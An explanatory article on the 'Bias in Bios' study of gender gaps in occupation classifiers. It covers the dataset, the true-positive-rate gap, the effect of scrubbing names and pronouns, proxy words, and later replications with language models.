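# Gender gaps in occupation classifiers: the findings of De-Arteaga et al. (2019)

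## What did the study test, and how?

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga et al., 2019) found that programs trained to guess people's occupations from online biographies were less likely to identify a woman's occupation correctly than a man's when few women worked in it, and less likely to identify a man's when few men did. Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as *Mrs* from the biographies narrowed these gaps but did not close them.

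The study tested occupation classifiers, which are programs that predict a person's occupation from the text of their biography. Developers build these programs from examples rather than hand-written rules. They supply many biographies whose occupations they already know, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its predictions match the known occupations as closely as possible. The developers then test the program on biographies that weren't used in training.

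Recruiters could use an occupation classifier to find out what job a candidate holds now, which is the simplest thing to establish about them. Automated systems already advertise vacancies and pick out candidates based partly on what people publish about themselves online. Some professional networks store a person's current job in a fixed field, but personal websites often do not, so recruiters browse them by hand. A classifier could take over this work, but its errors can harm candidates. A surgeon classified under another occupation may never see a vacancy for surgeons. De-Arteaga and colleagues call losses of this sort allocation harms, and they could also arise outside recruiting. *Social Norm Bias* (Cheng and Mackey, 2021), a later paper co-written by De-Arteaga and Adam Kalai, cites Google's "People Cards" and complaints on Twitter that Google's search results labelled famous women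 scientists as teachers while labelling their male peers correctly.

Nine researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Massachusetts Lowell, Microsoft Research and LinkedIn presented the study in Atlanta in January 2019, at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, then abbreviated FAT*. They collected their own data and built their own classifiers, so the results concern how standard methods handle this kind of text, not how any company's recruiting software treated applicants.

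### The biographies

The texts came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers searched sixteen of its crawls, from 2014 to 2018, for English lines that began with two capitalised words, as in a name, followed by "is a" or "is an", an optional qualifier and a job title. They took the titles from the occupational classification of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and kept the 28 most common in a small part of the archive. They merged some variants, counting an economics professor as a professor, for example. They treated two biographies as duplicates if the first name, last name and occupation matched and the middle names did not conflict.

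This left 397,340 biographies. Of these, 118,400 (about 30%) are of professors and 1,406 are of rappers, the smallest group. The median biography is 72 tokens long (roughly, words and punctuation marks), and the longest is 194.

Third-person biographies in English usually contain a gendered pronoun, which the researchers used as the gender label. People tend to write such biographies themselves or have someone who knows them do it, so the researchers think the label probably matches how the person identifies. The notes to the code that Microsoft released with the paper describe the label as "binary for simplicity".

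Men make up about 54% of LabHC's *Bias in Bios*, a slightly smaller online copy of the dataset, but their share varies widely by occupation. The counts below come from *Balancing the Scales* (2024), which used a later download of 393,423 of the texts.

| Occupation | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 3,689 | 289 | 93% |
| Nurse | 17,236 | 1,735 | 91% |
| Physician | 19,579 | 18,986 | 51% |
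| Professor | 53,290 | 64,820 | 45% |
| Accountant | 2,081 | 3,571 | 37% |
| Software engineer | 1,089 | 5,817 | 16% |
| Surgeon | 1,972 | 11,301 | 15% |

De-Arteaga and colleagues used 65% of the biographies for training, 10% for validation (checking choices made during development) and 25%, or 99,335 texts, for the final test. They split the data so that each occupation made up the same share of each portion. The test portion had to be large because some combinations of gender and occupation are rare. Even so, a few groups are small. The later download contains only 136 women among the rappers, so a quarter of the data would include about 34 of them, and classifying one more or one fewer correctly would change the group's measured success rate by three percentage points.

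### The task, with and without gender words

The first sentence of each biography states the person's occupation, so the researchers removed it before giving the text to the classifier. In their invented example, the biography opens "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", and the classifier has to predict *nurse* from the rest, which says that she graduated from Lehigh University with honours in 1998 and that Nancy has experience in weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes.

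The researchers tested every classifier on two versions of this task, one with the original text and one with "scrubbed" text, from which they had deleted explicit gender indicators. These were the subject's first name and eleven words: *he, she, her, his, him, hers, himself, herself, mr, mrs* and *ms*. Scrubbing Nancy Lee's biography removes only two words, the "She" that begins one sentence and the "Nancy" that begins the next. Everything else stays, including words such as *wife* and *mother* in other biographies.

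Scrubbing imitates the way an employer may remove names from applications to comply with the law or guard against prejudice. De-Arteaga et al. compare this practice to orchestras auditioning players behind a curtain. Testing classifiers with and without scrubbing shows how much of their unequal treatment depends on the words that a well-meaning developer would think to delete.

### Three classifiers

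A classifier works on numbers, so the researchers had to choose how to convert each biography into numbers. The paper calls the result a semantic representation. The researchers tried three, from crude to fairly elaborate, each with two versions of the text, for a total of six classifiers.

The simplest representation, **bag-of-words**, is a list with one position for every word in the vocabulary. A position holds 1 if the word occurs in the biography and 0 otherwise. Nancy Lee's text has 22 distinct words after the first sentence, so her list would contain 22 ones and the rest zeros; scrubbing reduces the ones to 20. The list does not record word order or repetition. *What's in a Name?* (Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by the same nine researchers and one more, used the same kind of list with a vocabulary of over 11,000 words.

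The classifier on top is a one-versus-all logistic regression. It consists of 28 separate yes-or-no models, one for each occupation. The model for occupation $y$ multiplies each entry of the list $x$ by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p_y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_y \cdot x + b_y)}}$$

The model predicts the occupation with the highest value. During training, a penalty on the squared weights ($L_2$ regularisation) keeps the model from relying too heavily on a few rare words. Each word has its own weight, so anyone can look up which words count for or against an occupation. Gender could affect predictions through these weights. If *she* is rare in surgeons' biographies, training can give it a negative weight for *surgeon*, which lowers the value for that occupation in every woman's biography that contains the word.

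**Averaged word embeddings.** A word embedding is a list of a few hundred numbers that represents one word, and words used in similar contexts have similar lists. The researchers used ready-made embeddings from a collection called fastText, which its makers had also trained on Common Crawl, though on a different part of it. They represented each biography by the average of the embeddings of its distinct words and applied the same logistic regression. In Nancy Lee's biography, *she* and *Nancy* are two of the 22 words averaged. The regression no longer has a separate weight for *she*, but related words such as *woman* or *mother* shift the average in similar directions, so the average can reflect gender even when no single word states it.

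**A recurrent neural network with attention.** The third classifier takes word order into account. It feeds the fastText embeddings one at a time into a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that carries a running state from word to word and learns how much of the old state to keep at each step. One GRU runs forwards through the text and another runs backwards. Joining their two states gives each word $t$ a new list of numbers, $h_t$, that depends on the words around it. In Nancy Lee's text, for example, the joined state for "surgery" reflects both the "weight loss" before it and the "patient support" after it.

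The network then has to boil a whole sequence of states down to one list, and it does so by attention, a weighted average in which the weights are themselves learned. It first calculates a score for each word,

$$u_t = w_a^{\top} \tanh(W_a h_t + b_a),$$

and then converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{u_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{u_{t'}}}$$

The exponentials make every weight positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. If a text had only three words, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The representation of the biography is the sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$, so a word with a large weight strongly affects the outcome. A last layer turns this representation into 28 probabilities, again with a softmax.

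The researchers trained this network end to end, so errors in predicting occupations shaped its representation of the text, including the attention weights. The two regressions use representations fixed in advance. The researchers kept the network's design modest so that they could inspect the attention weights for signs that it was using stand-ins for gender.

De-Arteaga and colleagues show the classifiers' overall accuracy only as bars in a chart, but Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise in *Null It Out* and reported exact figures. They classified 78.2% of occupations correctly with bag-of-words and 78.1% with fastText embeddings, using unscrubbed texts and slightly different representations (they added up word vectors where the original study averaged them). A program that always answered "professor" would be right about 30% of the time. The classifiers are therefore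 competent, and the gender gaps are not a by-product of poor overall accuracy.

### The true positive rate and the gender gap

Overall accuracy cannot show whether a classifier serves women and men equally well. For that, the study uses the true positive rate (TPR): of the people who really belong to an occupation, the share whom the classifier assigns to it. With $Y$ for the true occupation, $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted one and $G$ for gender, the rate for gender $g$ in occupation $y$ is

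$$\mathrm{TPR}_{g,y} = P[\hat{Y} = y \mid G = g,\ Y = y].$$

The TPR gender gap is the difference between the two genders' rates, here women's minus men's:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_{y} = \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{women},y} - \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{men},y}$$

An imaginary occupation has 200 women and 800 men in the test data. The classifier recognises 120 of the women and 640 of the men, so the rates are 0.60 and 0.80, and the gap is −0.20. A negative gap means that the classifier recognises a smaller share of the women in the occupation than of the men.

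Each of the 28 occupations has its own gap, which makes classifiers awkward to compare, so Romanov and colleagues combined the gaps into one score, the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared gap. Squaring makes large gaps count for more. Two occupations with gaps of −0.20 and 0 score 0.14, while two with gaps of −0.10 and 0.10 score 0.10, although the average size of the gap is the same. Researchers still use both the dataset and these measures. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) applies the measures to the large language model Llama 3.1. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), a paper on removing attributes such as gender from a model's representations, uses the biographies as a benchmark.

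The gap is closely related to a fairness criterion from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They consider a yes-or-no prediction in which "yes" is the desirable outcome, such as a loan, and ask that the people who merit it have the same chance of getting it whatever group they belong to. In symbols, with $A$ for the group,

$$P[\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0,\ Y = 1] = P[\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1,\ Y = 1].$$

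This is equality of opportunity. If we treat each occupation as its own yes-or-no question, the classifier satisfies the criterion for surgeons when their gap is zero. The classifier does not have to label equal numbers, or equal proportions, of women and men as surgeons. A perfect classifier would find far more male surgeons than female ones in these data and still have no gap. Romanov and colleagues stress the same point about an income classifier they tested. A higher rate for men meant that it was more likely to be correct in predicting a high income for a man, not that it was more likely to predict one.

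The TPR gap leaves out some things that matter for recruiting. Hardt and colleagues also define a stricter criterion, equalised odds, which additionally requires equal false positive rates, meaning that people outside a category are equally likely to be placed in it by mistake. The TPR gap ignores such mistakes. If a classifier labels a female physician a nurse, the gap for nurses does not change. The error lowers women's true positive rate among physicians, but any other wrong label would lower it by the same amount. A classifier that never recognises anyone in an occupation also has a gap of exactly zero there, as happened with two very small occupations in *Balancing the Scales*. Because the calculation uses only true labels, predictions and gender, it can show that a gap exists but not what produced it.

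The calculation leaves out people outside the gender binary, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that their two categories erase them. Cheng and Mackey later searched for biographies with pronouns such as *they*, *xe* and *hir*, and checked 2,000 of the *they* texts by hand to exclude plural uses. Professor was the only occupation with more than 20 usable biographies, and its 21 were too few for a reliable result.

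### Who is in the sample

People with biographies on the web differ from the workforce, and 30% of those in the data are professors, a far larger share than in any workforce. The authors acknowledge the difference but think it unlikely to undermine their findings. That seems right for the basic comparison, since each gap compares women with men in the same occupation. The gender shares are harder to generalize. Women make up 15% of the surgeons whose biographies fitted the search pattern, but their share of all surgeons may differ. The data also cover only 28 occupations, whereas a recruiter's software would have to classify people outside them, such as plumbers and bus drivers.

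The researchers also could not establish that the subjects had written their own biographies. They cite studies in which people described women and men differently, including one in which performance evaluators assigned negative attributes more often to women. Any difference in wording that a classifier picks up may therefore come from the person described or from someone else, such as an employer or a publicist.

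## How large were the gender gaps, and did they follow the share of women in an occupation?

With names and pronouns left in the text, the bag-of-words classifier correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons in the test data and 54.5% of the female surgeons, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. The test data contained roughly 490 female surgeons, so the standard error of this gap is two or three percentage points.

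Later work suggests that surgeons are an extreme case. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports on five neural-network classifiers for the same biographies. Among the occupations with enough people to judge, only surgeon and model had gaps larger than 0.1, the first in favour of men and the second in favour of women. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) trained the language model RoBERTa further to predict the occupations. Its absolute gaps added up to 2.35, or about 0.08 per occupation.

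De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted the gender gap in each of the 28 occupations against the share of its biographies that were about women. The classifiers tended to do better on women, relative to men, in occupations with a larger share of women. The correlation was 0.85 for bag-of-words, 0.86 for word embeddings and 0.82 for the neural network, where 1 would put every point on a rising straight line. It stayed above 0.7 after scrubbing. Three quite different representations gave nearly the same result, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one of them.

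With a correlation of 0.85, a straight line accounts for about 72% of the variation in the bag-of-words gaps (0.85² ≈ 0.72). The correlation does not measure the size of the gaps, and it would be the same if every gap were a tenth as large. Nor does it show by itself that the minority gender always has the lower rate. If every gap rose by 0.1, the correlation would not change, but women would have the higher rate in some occupations where they are the minority.

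De-Arteaga and colleagues say that their bag-of-words chart shows the gender gaps following the share of women in an occupation, but similar models have exceptions. In *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) trained their own bag-of-words classifier on the biographies. Its gaps favoured women among filmmakers, architects and pastors, who are mostly men in these data.

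### How a pronoun can shift a prediction

A correlation across occupations cannot show what produces the gaps, but Bayes' rule suggests one way in which they could arise. Suppose that every woman's biography contains *she* and every man's contains *he*, and that the pronoun is unrelated to the other words once the occupation is known. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{surgeon} \mid \text{words}, \textit{she})}{P(\text{other} \mid \text{words}, \textit{she})} = \frac{P(\text{surgeon} \mid \text{words})}{P(\text{other} \mid \text{words})} \times \frac{P(\textit{she} \mid \text{surgeon})}{P(\textit{she} \mid \text{other})}.$$

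The pronoun multiplies the odds by the last fraction. The following example illustrates this, though none of the trained classifiers performs this exact calculation. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data and about 47% of everyone else. The word *she* therefore multiplies the odds of "surgeon" by 0.146/0.47, or about 0.31, and *he* multiplies them by 0.854/0.53, or about 1.6.

| Odds of "surgeon" from the other words | Probability with *she* | Probability with *he* |
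|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 24% | 62% |
| 20 to 1 | 86% | 97% |

If a biography describes many operations and surgical fellowships, the program labels the person a surgeon whether the pronoun is "he" or "she." The pronoun determines the label only when the rest of the text is ambiguous, so a gap can come entirely from borderline biographies.

The calculation describes the data correctly. Under these assumptions, a woman is less likely to be a surgeon than a man with the same ambiguous text. Training that rewards correct predictions will therefore tend to give the pronoun some weight, which makes the classifier more likely to misclassify women who are surgeons.

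Chen and colleagues tested the role of such words directly. They multiplied their bag-of-words classifier's learned weights for gendered words by a chosen factor. Larger factors generally produced larger gaps, and negative factors shifted the gaps towards the other gender. This is better evidence of a cause than the correlation is, because only these weights changed. The evidence applies to a model simple enough to have a separate weight for each word.

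### Swapping the pronouns

In another test, De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted the first names from the test biographies, replaced each remaining gender indicator with its counterpart (*she* with *he*, for instance) and compared the same classifiers' predictions before and after these changes. They liken this to an experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious CVs and varied only the names.

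The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of the biographies (about 5,500) with bag-of-words, 12.2% (about 12,100) with word embeddings and 4.6% (about 4,600) with the neural network. These figures include changes from a correct label to a wrong one and from one wrong label to another. Some changes may also be due to the missing first name, which the original versions still had.

The researchers then looked for biographies that the bag-of-words classifier misclassified at first but classified correctly after the swap. The table lists the five most frequent confusions for each gender.

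| Subject | True occupation | Label before the swap | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Rapper | Model | 14.7% |
| Woman | Pastor | Teacher | 8.5% |
| Woman | Software engineer | Professor | 6.5% |
| Woman | Surgeon | Professor | 4.8% |
| Woman | Surgeon | Physician | 3.8% |
| Man | Paralegal | Attorney | 7.1% |
| Man | Interior designer | Architect | 4.7% |
| Man | Dietitian | Professor | 4.3% |
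| Man | Interior designer | Photographer | 3.5% |
| Man | Yoga teacher | Teacher | 3.3% |

In every row, the person belongs to the minority gender of their true occupation, as expected from the Bayes example. The paper explains its method with the example of a female surgeon whom the classifier labels a nurse, but the surgeon–nurse pair is not among the top five.

The paper defines each percentage as a share of the biographies, for one gender and one true occupation, that the classifier labelled correctly only after the swap. The 14.7% is therefore a share of the female rappers whom the classifier recognised only after the swap, not of all female rappers. Before the swap, the classifier had labelled that share as models.

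The published numbers do not fit this definition. The shares for male paralegals should add up to 100% over the 27 possible wrong labels. But the largest is 7.1%, and the others can be at most 3.3% each because that is the lowest figure in the men's list, so the total cannot exceed 93%. The researchers may have divided by all the women or men in the occupation instead. That would fit the 14.7% figure for female rappers, which is five of the roughly 34 in the test data. The direction of the confusions is more reliable than the exact percentages.

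The swap shows only what the classifier would predict if the same text used the other gender's pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish this from what it would predict if the person were of the other gender. If a female surgeon had lived as a man, she might have chosen another specialty, received different appointments or described the same career in different words. The swap changes none of this, so a biography that mentions a fellowship for women in surgery still mentions it after *she* is replaced with *he*.

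Chen and colleagues trained two larger language models, BERT and ALBERT, on the same task and compared the usual TPR gap with a swap gap, which they calculated by comparing a female and a male version of every biography. For nearly all occupations, the swap gap was closer to zero than the TPR gap. In a few cases, such as DJs and pastors, the two gaps had opposite signs. Swapping pronouns thus usually reveals only part of the difference in how well a classifier recognises women and men.

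### Other models and smaller samples

Orgad and Belinkov found a correlation of 0.78 between the TPR gap and women's share of an occupation with RoBERTa, a more modern design than any of the 2019 classifiers. When they tested the model on data with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, the correlation was 0.75. Balancing the test data could hardly have changed the correlation much, because the true positive rate for female surgeons depends only on female surgeons, however many men are in the test.

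The choice of measure matters more. Precision, the share of people labelled as surgeons who are surgeons, can also differ by gender. The correlation between the precision gap and women's share was 0.71 on the original test data, but −0.80 or −0.89 on the balanced data, depending on how Orgad and Belinkov balanced it. This is probably because female surgeons are rare in the original data, so mistakes make up more of the women with that label. Balancing removes this disadvantage. If the model needs stronger evidence to label a woman a surgeon, the women it labels are then more likely to be surgeons. Someone who measured only precision could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, depending on the test data.

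The amount of data also matters. Jourdan, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, drew 50 random samples at each of four sizes (10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000 biographies). They trained a separate copy of DistilBERT, a compact language model, on 70% of each sample and tested it on the rest, for a total of 200 classifiers. Every sample had the same proportion of women in each occupation as the full data.

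The gaps were unstable in the small samples. Most classifiers recognised male surgeons more often than female ones, but some did the reverse. A sample of 10,000 contains 51 female surgeons, of whom about 15 end up in the test portion, so a single classification changes their true positive rate by almost seven percentage points. Each sample also produces a different classifier. A company that tested one classifier on a dataset of this size could easily be wrong about which gender it favoured. With 120,000 biographies, the average gap for surgeons was clearly in men's favour.

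Jourdan and colleagues predicted that the gap for physicians, 49.5% of whom were women, would be zero or favour men. Even in the largest samples, the average gap favoured women. A balanced occupation can therefore have a gap. This is compatible with a strong correlation across occupations, since a trend line need not pass through zero where men and women are equally represented.

One reason may be that the effect of a pronoun depends on which other occupations are plausible. By the same Bayes calculation, *she* multiplies the odds of "physician" against "surgeon" by about 3.5, because women are 51% of physicians in the later download of the data and about 15% of surgeons. It multiplies the odds of "physician" against "nurse" by only 0.56, because women are 91% of nurses. The pronoun therefore makes a classifier less likely to mislabel a female physician as a surgeon but more likely to mislabel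 her as a nurse. De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest that a classifier may use gender to tell physicians from surgeons. But pronouns cannot fully explain the gap that Jourdan and colleagues found, because it grew when they gave everyone the same first name and the same gender's pronouns.

### Large language models

Researchers now also give the task to large language models without training them on the biographies. They put a biography in the prompt and ask for the person's occupation. Two papers from 2026 report results, but on different measures.

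*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* tests two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. They classified 72.4% and 71.5% of people correctly, respectively. Their RMS gaps, the root mean square measure introduced by Romanov and colleagues, were 0.285 and 0.256. These gaps are large. If the gap were the same size in every occupation, it would be 28.5 percentage points for the first model and 25.6 for the second.

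The scores come from a reduced, "lightweight" version of the dataset, so they do not show whether the Llama models have larger or smaller gender gaps than the 2019 classifiers. Smaller groups make each occupation's gap noisier, and this noise raises the RMS because the RMS squares the gaps. Noise is unlikely to explain most of the result, though, because the RMS gap fell to 0.065 for Llama 3.1 and 0.105 for Llama 3.2 when the researchers fixed the values of selected units in the models' last layer, a method meant to reduce bias.

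Both models were more accurate for women overall. Llama 3.1 classified 76.4% of women and 69.2% of men correctly. This does not mean it was more accurate for women in each occupation, because women and men hold different jobs and some jobs are easier to recognise. The RMS gap compares women and men within occupations but discards the direction of each gap. Neither overall accuracy nor the RMS gap shows whether the gaps follow women's share of an occupation.

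In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen openly available models with 0.36 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 30,000 biographies from the test data, listed the 28 occupations in the prompt and forced each model to answer with one of them. Accuracy ranged from 13.9% for the smallest model, SmolLM2-360M, to 74.6% for the largest, Gemma2-9B.

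Their gender gap is the total variation distance between the occupations that a model predicts for women and those it predicts for men. With $q_{g,y}$ for the share of gender $g$ to whom the model gives label $y$, it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} \left| q_{\text{women},y} - q_{\text{men},y} \right|.$$

The sixteen models scored between 13.3% and 28.7%. These scores are not comparable with TPR gaps, because the formula ignores people's true occupations. Even a perfect classifier would score above zero, because women and men hold different jobs. In the later download of the data, nurses, dietitians and physicians alone would give such a classifier a score of about 12%. A program that labelled everyone a professor would score zero. The model with the lowest score, SmolLM2-1.7B, was right only 28.7% of the time, so its score is poor evidence of fairness.

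Neither paper reports a correlation between TPR gaps and women's share of an occupation, so the 2019 pattern remains untested in these models. The models are also small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may behave differently.

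## Why did deleting names and pronouns not remove the gap?

Deleting names and pronouns left information about gender in the biographies, because the other words used to describe women and men in the same occupation also differ. The deletion narrowed the gaps, and accuracy stayed roughly the same. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the correlation between the gender gap and women's share of an occupation fell from above 0.8 for all three classifiers to 0.74 for bag-of-words, 0.71 for word embeddings and 0.74 for the neural network.

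Romanov and colleagues measured the size of the gaps with a bag-of-words classifier of their own:

| Measure | Original text | Scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|
| RMS gap | 0.173 | 0.111 |
| Largest gap in any occupation | 0.511 | 0.385 |
| True positive rate, averaged over occupations | 0.788 | 0.785 |

Deleting names and pronouns cut the RMS gap by about a third and the largest gap by a quarter, and the classifier still identified almost as many people's occupations correctly. But in one occupation, the shares of women and men it identified correctly still differed by 38.5 percentage points.

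First names also affect newer models' predictions. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) used 135 women's and 135 men's biographies from each occupation, inserted different first names into the same texts, and asked Llama 3.1 for the occupation. The model was right more often when the name's perceived gender matched the stereotype of the occupation. Since only the name changed, it caused the difference. Deleting names therefore removes one influence on the predictions, but not the only one.

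### Gender in the remaining words

De-Arteaga and colleagues set out what would have to be true for scrubbing to work completely. A classifier $f$ receives only the scrubbed text $\tilde{x}$. Its true positive rate for gender $g$ in occupation $y$ is the total probability of the texts that it labels $y$:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_{g,y} = \sum_{\tilde{x}:\, f(\tilde{x}) = y} P(\tilde{x} \mid G = g,\ Y = y).$$

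If each scrubbed biography were as likely to appear among the women in an occupation as among the men, any classifier would be expected to label the same share of women and men correctly. A gap too large to be chance therefore means that the scrubbed biographies still differ by gender. They can also differ without producing a gap, because some differences never change the label.

The researchers checked for such differences by training programs to predict gender from scrubbed biographies. A program could do well at this just by recognising occupations, because a text about nursing is usually about a woman. To rule this out, they took 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of the 21 occupations that had enough of both, for 42,000 training texts, and balanced the test data in the same way. The bag-of-words program was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for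 random guessing.

Even this modest signal could produce a large gap. For example, a classifier could label a biography "surgeon" whenever the bag-of-words program predicts "man". If those predictions are 65.5% accurate for surgeons of each gender, the classifier would recognise 65.5% of the male surgeons and 34.5% of the female surgeons, a gap of 31 percentage points. A real occupation classifier relies mainly on words about the work, so its gap should normally be much smaller.

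Adding more words to the deletion list would not solve the problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted how often each word occurs against its correlation with gender, and concluded that deleting every correlated word would not be feasible. They compare the remaining words to the sound of a musician's shoes at an orchestra audition, which can reveal gender from behind the curtain unless the orchestra rolls out a carpet or asks players to take off their shoes. *Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000), the study behind this comparison, concluded that screens helped women get hired, but some of its estimates have large standard errors and one effect persistently went the other way.

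### Which words act as proxies?

De-Arteaga and colleagues used the neural network's attention weights to look for proxies for gender. They first added up the weights that the gender-guessing network gave to each word across the test biographies. The words with the highest totals were *women*, *husband*, *mother*, *woman* and *female*, in that order. They then compared two occupation classifiers, one with the explicit gender indicators and one without. The classifier without them gave *women* larger weights in every occupation. Weights for the other candidates changed similarly, though less for *husband*.

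The researchers take this as a sign that the network uses these words in place of the missing pronouns. But the attention weights in a biography add up to 1, so removing *she* shifts its weight to other words, including words unrelated to gender. This may explain some of the increase. Comparing the increase for *women* with the increase for some neutral words would show how much.

When the researchers gave unscrubbed biographies to the network trained on scrubbed text, it assigned far more attention to *she* than the network trained on unscrubbed text did. They attribute this to the ready-made embeddings, which place *she* close to words that the network had learned to use. A developer who scrubs the training data but forgets to scrub candidates' biographies could therefore end up with a classifier that is very sensitive to pronouns.

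All of this assumes that words with large attention weights strongly affect the prediction, which researchers dispute. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is left out. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a review of the debate, they found that attention was often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures (how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input), and that quite different attention weights could often give the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights in trained classifiers and concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that such findings do not rule out attention as an explanation,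 and proposed four tests of when it can serve as one.

The debate mostly concerned bidirectional recurrent networks with a single attention mechanism, the design De-Arteaga and colleagues used, so the doubts apply directly to their search for proxies. Each attention weight belongs to a hidden state that reflects the neighbouring words as well as the word itself, which complicates the search further.

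Regression weights are better evidence, because in a bag-of-words regression a word's weight is exactly what the word adds to an occupation's score. Cheng, Mackey and colleagues looked at the six occupations with the most uneven gender shares, including surgeon, nurse and software engineer. They searched for words with large weights in both the occupation classifier and a classifier that predicted gender, and found *miss*, *mom*, *wife*, *mother* and *husband* among them. These classifiers were also trained on scrubbed text, so at least some proxies do affect predictions.

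### Different descriptions or different work?

Words such as *wife* have little to do with anyone's job, but other differences between women's and men's biographies may be relevant to it. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open two explanations for these differences. Women and men may describe the same work differently, and the researchers cite an analysis of LinkedIn profiles that found women were more modest about their accomplishments. Or women and men may specialise in different parts of an occupation, so that accurate descriptions of their work use different words.

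Specialisation can produce a gap even if the classifier makes no use of gender. Suppose that an occupation has two specialties, and that the classifier recognises 80% of the people in the first and 50% of those in the second, whatever their gender. If 30% of the women and 70% of the men work in the first, the true positive rates are

$$\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{women}} = 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.59, \qquad \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{men}} = 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.71.$$

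The gap is −0.12, although a man and a woman in the same specialty have the same chance of being recognised.

The imaginary classifier is biased by the paper's measure, the TPR gap, but not if "bias" means only decisions that depend on gender. Under either definition, a recruiter who uses the classifier will miss a larger share of the women than of the men. Deleting gendered words would not help here, though more training examples from the second specialty might. The study does not compare people within specialties, so it cannot show how much of the remaining gap arises this way.

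### Forcing the gap to zero

Romanov and colleagues tried to shrink the remaining gap by adding a training penalty that grew when the classifier's confidence in a person's true occupation was related to the word embedding of the person's name. Names carry information about gender and race, so the penalty should discourage the classifier from using either. The names are needed only during training. On scrubbed text the penalty made very little difference, with the best setting lowering the RMS gap from 0.111 to 0.107 and another raising it to 0.112. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the classifier had learned peculiarities of its training texts. In the setting that raised the gap, the RMS gap on the training biographies was only 0.05.

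A cruder method, post-processing, can remove the gap entirely. It leaves the trained classifier unchanged but sets different cut-offs for women and men so that their true positive rates match. Cheng and colleagues used it to bring the RMS gap to zero in classifiers trained on scrubbed biographies, then examined which women benefit.

Suppose a classifier gives two female surgeons scores of 0.45 and 0.30, and the developer lowers the cut-off for women from 0.5 to 0.4. The classifier now labels the first woman a surgeon but still misses the second. Moving the cut-off doesn't change how the classifier ranks the women, so if it ranks women higher when their biographies resemble men's, it will still do so.

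To test for this, Cheng and colleagues built a program that scores how much a scrubbed biography reads like those of women in the data. It told women's biographies from men's with 68% accuracy, and the weights it gave to words correlated fairly well (0.68) with human ratings of how feminine or masculine the words are. Within each occupation, they calculated how closely this score tracked the occupation classifier's confidence, using only the women's biographies. They then correlated the results with women's share of each occupation. If this second correlation is high, then the more men dominate an occupation, the more the classifier favours women whose biographies read as masculine, which they call social norm bias.

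Some of this could be legitimate, because a word the scoring program rates as slightly masculine, such as *computer*, can also be good evidence that someone is a software engineer. Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis without words clearly tied to the occupation, which left about 40% of the vocabulary. The table gives the correlations after post-processing.

| Representation | All words | Words not tied to the occupation |
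|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Word embeddings | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| BERT | 0.46 | −0.04 |

The pattern weakens in the two simpler classifiers and disappears in BERT, a language model that takes each word's context into account, so words about the work may account for the whole pattern in BERT. For the simpler classifiers, the check does not rule out specialisation as an explanation. It treated a word as tied to an occupation only if the word was unusually common among both the women and the men in that occupation, so a term from a specialty with very few men could stay in the analysis. The correlations also show how consistent the pattern is across occupations, not how much it affects any one woman.

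Other methods reduced social norm bias but brought back some of the gap. Adversarial training gave the lowest correlation for bag-of-words, 0.41, with an RMS gap of 0.14. In this method, a second program is trained to predict gender from the classifier's predictions, and the classifier is trained to prevent that.

### Scrubbed text in later language models

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, trained RoBERTa on scrubbed biographies. The model was 1.3 times as likely to classify a surgeon correctly if the surgeon was a man. They measured the gap as the ratio of women's true positive rate to men's, rather than the difference, and found that this ratio was about 6.5% higher for every additional ten percentage points in women's share of an occupation. The 2019 pattern also appears in a much stronger model, even with the pronouns removed.

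The biographies alone are enough to produce the pattern of gaps. Any stereotypes RoBERTa may have picked up from its earlier training on a large body of general text explain little of it. When Steed and colleagues started from random weights, so that the model learned only from the biographies, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the gaps across occupations stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.93 with the original ones).

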